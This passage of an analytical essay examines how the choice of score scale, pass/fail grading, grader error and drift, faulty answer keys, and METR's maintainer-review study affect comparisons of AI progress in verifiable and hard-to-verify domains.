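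This doesn't prove that R-Zero works better on open-ended tasks. The unverifiable scores are mostly win rates against other models, judged by AI, plus a rubric score for creative writing. A log-odds unit on these measures may represent more or less ability than a unit on a mathematics test. On a third model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, R-Zero gained less on the unverifiable tasks in both points and log-odds, though both gains were tiny. So "roughly half" describes the gains in points fairly well, but it isn't good evidence that the models learned half as much.

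Other results from the experiment don't depend on the units. J-Zero beat R-Zero on every unverifiable benchmark with both Qwen3 models. With the smaller model, J-Zero's average scores kept rising through ten rounds of training, while those of R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined.

### Achievement gaps in schools

Education researchers face the same problem when they ask whether one group of pupils is falling further behind another. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American schools reported the percentage of pupils who scored as "proficient". Andrew Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that this percentage misrepresents trends in the gaps between groups, because it depends on where the pass mark is set.

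Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, group A's average is one standard deviation above group B's, and both groups then improve by half a standard deviation. If the pass mark is at B's original average, A's pass rate rises from 84% to 93% and B's from 50% to 69%, so the gap narrows from 34 points to 24. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above A's original average, A's pass rate rises from 16% to 31% and B's from 2% to 7%, so the gap widens from 14 points to 24.

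Full test scores avoid the pass mark but still have arbitrary units. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied the reading scores of black and white American children from kindergarten to third grade. They searched for order-preserving scales that would make the gap grow as much or as little as possible. One set of scores came from the ECLS-K, a national survey of children who started kindergarten in 1998, and the other from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test (PIAT). The gaps below are in standard deviations of the scores in each grade:

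| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K, published scale | 0.40 | about 0.75 | about +0.35 |
| ECLS-K, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K, most growth | 0.11 | 0.73 | +0.62 |
| PIAT, published scale | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| PIAT, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| PIAT, most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |

The extreme PIAT scales are implausible because they treat children within a few broad bands as almost identical. But Bond and Lang also built a smooth scale by choosing the one on which kindergarten scores best matched the children's earlier vocabulary scores. Although this scale was not chosen to remove the growth in the PIAT gap, the gap fell on it from 0.24 to 0.19.

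The ECLS-K results depend so much on the choice of scale partly because the early and late scores hardly overlap. About 95% of children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest-scoring third grader, so a new scale can stretch the differences among younger children while barely changing those among older children. Changing the scale of an AI benchmark can have the same effect when old models all score near the bottom and new ones near the top.

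Gaps at a single date depend much less on the choice of scale than changes in gaps do. *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability* (Nielsen, 2015) calculates how far the true scale would have to differ from the published one to reverse a conclusion. For the black-white reading gap in a 1997 survey, the two scales would have to differ by at least 2 standard deviations at some point. For the change in the reading gap between richer and poorer pupils from 1990 to 2002, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations was enough. Nielsen could reverse the sign of every change in a gap by changing the scale, but often no scale could reverse a gap at one date.

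By analogy, "AI is worse at judgement than at coding" should be a safer claim than "AI is falling further behind at judgement". But Nielsen's groups took the same test, whereas models take different tests in coding and judgement, so even the claim about level needs an anchor to make the scores comparable.

### Does AI capability have a y-axis?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) applies this criticism to AI as a whole. To say that progress has sped up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, we need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of capability, as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI.

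A score on a mathematics benchmark measures skill at answering its questions, which is related to being good at mathematics but is not the same thing. We can rank two models even if the score, the skill and the ability we care about are only loosely related, but we can compare the sizes of two gains only if those relationships are almost exact. Somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a test is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better.

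Elo ratings, which rank players or models by who beats whom, have consistent units, but those units measure chances of winning. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, and Lewis sees no reason to call it a thousand times better at coding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gets its units from the logistic curve. Lewis cites a test by the index's developers in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well ($R^2$ of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). With a straight line, equal gains in points are equal gains in ability, so U in the opening example really would fall behind and then catch up. Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem for the index's broad trend, which looks much the same when ranks replace the values. A comparison of two rates is more sensitive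 to that choice because it depends on how much weight the curve gives each part of the scale.

Steady progress in scores appears as exponential growth in time horizons. Lewis estimates that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes. If every hour counted as the same amount of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all previous progress in AI. The choice of scale also affects comparisons between domains. If horizons of 16 hours in V and 1 hour in U both double in the same period, the domains improve at the same rate measured in doublings, but V improves sixteen times as fast measured in hours.

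### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis's other main objection is that benchmark builders adapt to the models. A test that all models pass or all models fail is of little use, so builders look for tasks that separate the current models from one another. If progress slowed but each new benchmark were more sensitive to small differences in ability, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The statistical model behind the index can separate these two changes only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

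Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about 2 times without a statistical correction that pulls the estimates towards zero. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared just as reasoning models arrived. Lewis suggests that the acceleration in 2024 may come partly from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. This could also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, showed no acceleration.

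Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the models really had sped up and the index had correctly allowed for the sharper benchmarks. But many of the new tests were in verifiable domains, so if they exaggerated progress there, V would appear to jump or to improve faster than U even if the true rates had stayed equal.

### What survives a change of scale

Some scales are more believable than others, and Lewis accepts that people can often rank differences without having a unit for them. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Nielsen similarly notes that a student who scores 1500 on an admissions test is presumably closer in achievement to one who scores 1510 than to one who scores 1000. An analyst can therefore still study rates by checking whether a conclusion holds across several plausible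 scales. A study that finds slower progress in U in points, log-odds and failure rates is more convincing than one that reports only points. In the opening example, the three measures disagree, so the scores alone would not justify a conclusion.

Some findings hold under every order-preserving change of scale. If ability rises in V and stays flat in U, no such change can create progress in U. But it is hard to show that U is really flat. If ability in U rises even slightly, a change of scale could remove the difference, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero may be too hard to detect progress. Likewise, if models start out worse at U than at V and end up better at U, they have improved more at U on any scale that covers both domains. Raw scores that cross on two separate benchmarks don't establish this reversal without an anchor that links the two scales.

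The calendar lag, which is the same on every version of a common scale, can reveal a problem that a comparison of rates hides. Suppose that V and U start level at zero, after which V gains 1 unit a year and U gains 0.5. The table shows their progress on this scale and on a logarithmic version of it:

| Year | V | U | V, log base 2 | U, log base 2 | Years until U reaches V's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
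| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

On the original scale, U improves half as fast as V. On the logarithmic scale the gap is always 1, so both improve at the same rate, though that rate slows over time. The lag grows from one year to eight on either scale. Whenever V stays ahead and both domains keep improving, some scale makes the gap constant. Equal rates therefore imply a constant lag only if progress on that scale is also steady. For a forecast of when judgement will reach coding's present level, the lag and its trend matter more than whether the rates look equal.

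### Scales with a practical meaning

Another solution is to choose units that matter for a decision. In a follow-up study, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. They report that the gap still appeared to grow rapidly in the early grades, but was large and roughly constant once they corrected for measurement error. The new scale gives the gap a concrete meaning, though a scale based on later earnings might show a different trend.

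Lewis considers economic measures the least bad for AI. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Prices and revenue also depend on competition and on how quickly companies adopt the technology, so they are a poor guide to whether the models themselves improve more slowly at judgement.

Human working time is a more relevant scale than underlying ability because a manager deciding whether to give a model a 40-hour project cares about hours. Lewis objects that a task has no fixed length, since a task that takes one person two hours might take another person one hour or four. But if the second person is faster or slower by about the same factor on every task, choosing different people multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. For example, if evaluators time coding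 tasks with average programmers and research tasks with unusually fast experts, the research tasks will seem too short and models will seem further behind in research than they are, but the comparison of doubling times will still be valid.

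## Pass marks, noisy graders and faulty answer keys

Even on a well-chosen scale, a comparison of rates depends on how graders produce the scores. On hard-to-verify tasks, graders often record only whether an attempt is good enough, they sometimes misjudge attempts, and their standards can change between rounds of testing. Any of these can make a domain seem to start lower or improve more slowly than it does.

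### Fourteen requirements instead of one verdict

*AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a judge. In 2026 a researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the paper. In the experiment, the judge is a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels of an image, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. After six pixels, the judge picks a winner. The players choose pixels with a search algorithm that explores many ways the game could continue. A correct reproduction needs both a trained judge and a working game.

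Each model made three attempts, which the researcher marked against a list of 14 requirements:

| Model | What the attempts achieved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on a digit classifier but soon got lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the classifier correctly, but then failed to train it on six pixels, played at random or made other conceptual mistakes |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Built neither the judge nor the game correctly; GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders |
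| GPT-4o | Used placeholders or got the search wrong |
| o1 | Built a real search and debate in one attempt out of three |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | Looked mostly correct but had subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Largely succeeded in most attempts, and in all three by GPT-5.6 |

On a pass/fail scale, almost every attempt before GPT-5 scores zero, so the ability seems to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, three years before the pass/fail result changed. Some of the later attempts failed only because a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two opponents cooperate. Pass/fail grading gives these attempts the same zero as GPT-3's abandoned classifier.

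The researcher also argues that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023. Attempts were so far from correct that an automatic checker could have found almost no difference between them, so training against one would have seemed hopeless. Once models produced partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. This argument is slightly at odds with the first finding, because a list that could already detect progress at GPT-3.5 would have given a checker something to reward. But it raises a problem for comparisons of domains. If analysts call a task hard to verify only while models are bad at it, tasks with fast progress will keep moving into the verifiable group, and the remaining tasks will show slow progress because of how they were selected. Analysts can prevent this by fixing the labels before they look at the trend.

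One task can't establish how fast AI improves at judgement-heavy work in general. The researcher wrote the checklist, and its 14 items aren't equal steps in ability. The original paper was public throughout, so newer models may have learned more about it in training. Above all, the task produces code that somebody can run and inspect. Experts would find it much harder to agree on 14 requirements for a good research agenda.

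### The debate over emergent abilities

Several years earlier, AI researchers argued about a similar pattern across models of different sizes rather than different dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author Jason Wei later proposed verifier's law, started the argument. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores jumped.

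Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $q$, and the digits are independent, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability $q^L$. The same formula shows what happens to a task with 14 requirements:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
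|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Meeting an average of 11 requirements instead of 7 barely changes the pass rate, while meeting 13.9 instead of 12.6 raises it by 64 percentage points. Small samples make early progress even harder to see. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time has only a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can make a model fail several, but the general pattern doesn't depend on independence.

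Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect match, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

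But scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two multiple-choice exams still began to rise sharply at a certain point in training when the metric was the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that their results on addition fell into separate clusters even under a continuous metric. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its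 threshold.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that when a benchmark reports only whether a quality score exceeds a threshold, a smooth rise in the score appears as a sudden jump in the reported result. A flat or suddenly rising pass rate is therefore weak evidence that ability has followed the same pattern. The same applies when an expert judges overall quality without a checklist. Coding benchmarks can reduce this problem by including hundreds of tasks of varying difficulty, so that some are always near the limit of what models can do. A judgement benchmark with only a few demanding tasks may show no progress for years.

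Partial credit also has a drawback, since meeting 12 of 14 requirements may be worth nothing to the person who wanted the experiment done. It's better for estimating how fast models are approaching the pass mark, while the pass rate shows whether they have reached it.

### Random error in the scores

Suppose that a grader's marks are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but correct on average for every model. Such noise doesn't bias the estimated rate. It only makes the estimate less precise. If models typically lie $s$ units from the trend line and grading adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the rate becomes

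$$\text{SE(rate)} = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{n}\,S_t}$$

where $n$ is again the number of models and $S_t$ the standard deviation of their release dates. With 16 models over two years and $s = 0.4$, grading noise of 0.3 raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.22 units a year. An analyst would need 25 models instead of 16 to recover the lost precision.

The noise is harmless only when it affects the scores on the vertical axis. If the analyst plots judgement scores against measured coding ability instead of release date, errors in the coding scores flatten the line. For example, if true coding ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the line will be a fifth too shallow, so a true gain of 1 unit of judgement per unit of coding will appear as 0.8.

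Mistakes in pass/fail grading are not harmless in this way. A grader can only err by failing a good attempt or passing a bad one, so the errors depend on how good the models are. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, call it a common misconception that errors in the outcome never cause bias. Their main example is a survey question about receiving food stamps, but they note that the problem also arises when researchers make a subjective classification, such as whether an economy is in recession.

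### A ceiling and a floor

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $c$ the chance that the grader passes a good attempt and $f$ the chance that the grader passes a bad one. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = f + (c - f)\,p$$

A model that always succeeds scores only $c$, the ceiling, and one that always fails scores $f$, the floor. The score therefore changes by only $c - f$ times the change in the true success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for AI judges, and Meyer and Mittag obtain the same shrinkage for survey data.

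Suppose models are equally good in V and U, and gain 1 log-odds unit a year in both. Tests grade V perfectly, so $c = 1$. In U, human graders never pass a bad attempt but reject 30% of good ones, so $c = 0.7$. A ceiling this low is realistic, since maintainers in one study approved only 68% of software patches written by people.

| Year | Score in V (the true rate in both) | Score in U | Gap in points | V's gain in log-odds | U's gain in log-odds |
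|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 4 | | |
| 1 | 27% | 19% | 8 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 15 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 22 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 88% | 62% | 26 | 1 | 0.43 |

U seems to start lower and fall further behind on both scales, although the models are equally capable in both domains throughout. Over the four years, V gains 76 points and U gains 53, or 70% as many. In log-odds, the distortion is small at first and grows as the models improve. Low discrimination would instead shrink the log-odds gains by the same proportion every year, so results from high-scoring models can help distinguish it from this distortion.

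A floor causes the opposite error among weak models. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The measured success rate is then too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. A rise from 20% to 90% would look like a rise from 42% to 84%, so the early models would look better than they were and progress would look too slow.

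Majumdar found that the leading models' scores on most writing benchmarks cluster well below the maximum, and a ceiling might also explain this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, separates saturation, where the top models are tied near the benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, where they are tied for some other reason. The two are hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rarely available. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which can't show whether models have stopped improving or graders can no longer detect the improvement.

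If $c$ and $f$ are known, the correction is simple:

$$p = \frac{\text{score} - f}{c - f}$$

Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from answers that both people and the AI judge have graded. Dividing by $c - f$ magnifies any uncertainty in the score, and estimating the error rates adds more uncertainty. For the judge in their example, with 100 good and 100 bad answers graded by people, their formula gives an interval of about 9 points either side of a corrected score of 50%, however many test questions there are. They also treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. These assumptions are reasonable when work is just laborious to check, but not when experts disagree about what counts as good.

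Reusing one correction for every model also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate whichever model it is grading, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. This assumption may well fail over several years. If newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot, $f$ rises with release date. Suppose that true success stays at 30% and $c$ stays at 0.9 while $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The score then rises from 34% to 48% without any progress. A correction based on the old error rates would make the false rise larger, from 30% to 47.5%. In every case Meyer and Mittag examined in their food stamp data, correcting for constant error rates made the bias worse when the error rates weren't constant.

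### Faulty answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

An answer key can be wrong too, so even an automatically graded benchmark may have a ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with AI models' answers as supporting evidence. The experts confirmed 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left the other 689 as uncertain.

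The problems varied greatly by subject. The table covers only the 1,832 questions that were not confirmed at the first stage, so its percentages are not error rates for the whole exam.

| Subject | Valid question | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 60% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 59% |
| Chemistry | 73% | 67% |
| Physics | 30% | under 30% |
| Engineering; humanities and social science; other | 22–27% | under 30% |

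The low figures have a different cause from the high ones. In mathematics, 37% of the answers were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly couldn't decide whether a question or answer was valid. The exam looks verifiable because every question has a short reference answer, but in these subjects it is hard to judge what that answer should be when writing the key.

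Differences like these can distort comparisons between subjects. Suppose the key is right for 90% of questions in one subject and 70% in another, and a wrong key always fails a correct answer. Models that answer half the questions correctly in both subjects will score 45% and 35%. When their true success rate reaches 80%, they will score 72% and 56%. The gap grows from 10 points to 16 because of the keys alone.

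Zhai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the exam before and after the repairs. Scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer the experts had changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The rise was largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science. Errors in the original exam were therefore part of the reason models looked weaker in some subjects than in others.

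The repairs narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8. The ceiling formula predicts that removing a ceiling that applies equally to all models should widen the gaps between them, so the faulty questions seem to have affected some models more than others.

The repaired exam also creates a problem for anyone tracking progress by subject. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and put doubtful questions in other fields in the uncertain group. An analyst who switches from the old exam to the new one partway through a trend will see scores jump in the repaired subjects but not in the humanities. This would look like the one-off jump that the jump hypothesis predicts for verifiable domains.

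### When the grader changes

Many benchmarks for open-ended work use an AI model as the judge, and the people who run them eventually replace it with a newer one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three judges gave to the same machine-learning research proposals. Any systematic difference in the scores therefore came from the judges.

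Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by 0.33 standard deviations of the scores, although many researchers expect newer judges to be stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set built for testing judges, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and using it instead of its predecessor to pick the top 30% changed 59% of the selection.

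Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change that a new judge can cause. If the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient, the effect is like a change in the benchmark's difficulty, and an analyst can recalibrate the scores. If it ranks the proposals in a different order, no conversion of the old scores will work, so the new judge has to score everything again. If its scores no longer separate good proposals from bad, as with Mistral-Small 3.2, the benchmark has lost its discrimination and the judge shouldn't be used. Zhang and Yang recommend checking for all three with about 200 test gradings before switching judges.

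Even a simple shift in a judge's leniency can distort a trend. If work in U really improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year, and a judge that is 0.33 standard deviations more lenient replaces the original during a two-year study, the measured gain is 1.33 instead of 1, so progress seems a third faster than it was. A stricter judge would make progress seem slower. The tests used in V would stay the same.

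Grading can change even when the judge model stays the same. Its instructions may change, which *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated by having the same model grade again with a prompt to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. The material may also change. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge whose grades gradually diverge from people's because it is grading different kinds of cases. A judge checked against human grades on the short answers of 2024 may not match them on the long reports of 2026. Grades can also vary when the same judge is run again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), repeated runs of the same Claude Sonnet judge on part of a chatbot benchmark changed the leader about 12% of the time with one version and 15% with another. This variation is mostly random noise, so averaging several runs reduces it.

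Human graders' standards can also drift. An experiment plan that impressed reviewers in 2024 might seem routine two years later, when they have seen many better ones. If models improve by 1 unit a year in U and the reviewers' standard rises by 0.4 units a year, the measured rate is only 0.6. The tests in V keep the same standard, so U will seem to improve more slowly even if the true rates are equal. METR's verbal grades for evaluation design would understate the year's progress if the graders' standard rose during that year.

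The best protection is to grade the old outputs again alongside the new ones, in random order and without telling the graders which model produced which. A uniform change in strictness then affects old and new outputs equally and cancels out in the comparison. This works even after developers have withdrawn the old models, as long as somebody saved their outputs.

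## Pull requests graded by tests and by maintainers

METR's March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, is the cleanest available comparison of verifiable and hard-to-verify success. It compares how automatic tests and the software's own maintainers graded the same code. Because the tasks, models and outputs are identical under both graders, any difference in the scores comes from the grading. Reviewers graded old and new models' work together without knowing which model had produced it.

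The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In everyday work, a developer submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer merges it into the project or asks for changes. Maintainers also care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

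METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from its style. The maintainers saw the same problem several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

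The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as the ceiling and divides every model's merge rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets a normalised score of 50%.

METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and its main analysis uses maintainer reviews only of the 265 that passed. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and they would have merged a patch for only one of the problems. METR didn't choose these patches at random, but correcting for the error hardly changed the results.

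### A large gap in level

On average, the models scored 24.2 points higher on the tests than on normalised merge rate. The standard error is 2.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

METR counted a patch as merged only if it passed the tests, so the raw merge rate could never exceed the test score. It is fairer to compare the AI patches that passed with the human patches, which also passed. Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, but METR's figures imply that they approved a little under 40% of those AI patches.

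METR calculates its standard errors as if the 68% were exact, but 47 patches are too few to measure it precisely. The true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the level gap between about 18 and 30 points, large even at the lower end.

The gap doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after a review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. However, METR also made the models look better by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which projects normally expect developers to write.

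The reasons for rejection show some progress that the merge rate does not. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

A smaller study by the same organisation had already found a gap in level. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two other projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they were. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need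 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

A model with a true merge rate of 18% would still have a 5% chance of failing all 15 reviews, so the result of zero doesn't show that the true rate was close to zero. The tasks were much larger than those in the later study, with human patches averaging more than 500 changed lines instead of about 17. The study tested only one model, so it couldn't measure a rate of improvement. METR suggested that performance on the "softer" goals might be lagging behind core functionality but improving at a similar pace, which is the level hypothesis.

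### A fragile gap in rate

The later study covered five models, enough for a first attempt at measuring the rate of improvement. METR's counts of passing patches imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. Normalised merge rates rose by about 18.5 points a year, which is 9.6 less. The standard error of the difference is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. METR calls this only weak evidence that progress is slower under maintainer review.

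The study could hardly have estimated the yearly rate gap more precisely with models released so close together. The five release dates run from June 2024 to September 2025, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 years. Dividing the standard error of the level gap, 2.7, by 0.45 predicts a standard error of 6 for the rate gap, close to the 5.5 that METR reported. A study would need a standard error of about 3.4 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.6 points a year. If it measured the level gap as precisely as this one did, it would need models released over a little more than two years instead of 15 months.

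METR repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives each gap in points, with its standard error in brackets:

| Analysis | Level gap | Yearly rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Merge rates not divided by 68% | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Patches over 80% of the way to mergeable, not normalised | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Frontier models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
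| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is at least 18 points in every row, while the rate gap ranges from −12 to 24. Without normalisation, the rate gap looks large and statistically significant, but part of it comes from reviewers also rejecting a third of good human patches. The normalised gap depends on the estimated 68% approval rate for human patches. It would be about 5 points a year if the true approval rate were 55%, and about 12 if it were 81%.

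The analysis of frontier models leaves out only GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when GPT-5 came out. Removing it cuts the estimated rate gap by more than half, to 4.1. The reported standard error is 12.1, but the precision rule gives about 6.4 for the remaining four release dates, and METR doesn't explain the difference. With either standard error, the gap is indistinguishable from zero.

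Merge rates rose faster than test scores in scikit-learn but more slowly in Sphinx and pytest. If the true gap between the two rates of increase were the same in all three projects, differences this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. AI therefore seems to be approaching the standards of some projects, or their maintainers, faster than those of others. To generalise to other software, the three projects should be treated as the units of analysis. The average gap is 11 points a year, but its standard error is then about 12, twice the standard error METR reported for patches from these particular projects.

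### Why a points gap would widen anyway

If maintainers accept a constant share of the patches that pass the tests, the merge rate cannot exceed that share. The gap in percentage points between the test score and the merge rate then widens as test scores rise, even though the passing patches are no worse than before.

Something similar happened in METR's data. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of passing patches, the normalised gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. It widened by 9.6, so the accepted share may have risen a little. That rise is too small to distinguish from chance, because only 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests and the standard error on its normalised share alone is about 13 points. Newer models also solve harder problems, so their passing patches aren't directly comparable with those of older models.

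The comparison of rates also changes with the units. According to straight lines through METR's results, the test score rose from about 33% to 69% over the period, and the normalised merge rate from 17% to 40%:

| Measure of progress | Tests | Maintainers | Which is faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 36 | 23 | Tests |
| Log-odds gained | 1.5 | 1.2 | Tests, by less |
| Growth in success rate | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold | Maintainers |
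| Fall in failure rate | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold | Tests |

Three of the four measures favour the tests, but in log-odds the merge rate improved about 80% as fast as the test pass rate, and in percentage points about 65% as fast. A good part of the gap in improvement therefore comes from the choice of units, and the gap was already close to the smallest the data could detect.

### Time horizons in minutes

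METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. SWE-bench Verified gives a rough range for how long each problem would take a person, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR replaced each range with a middle value and used these times to estimate each model's 50% horizon.

| Model | Release | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 min | 2 min | 2.0 |
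| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 min | 6 min | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 min | 4 min | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 min | 2 min | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 min | 8 min | 6.3 |

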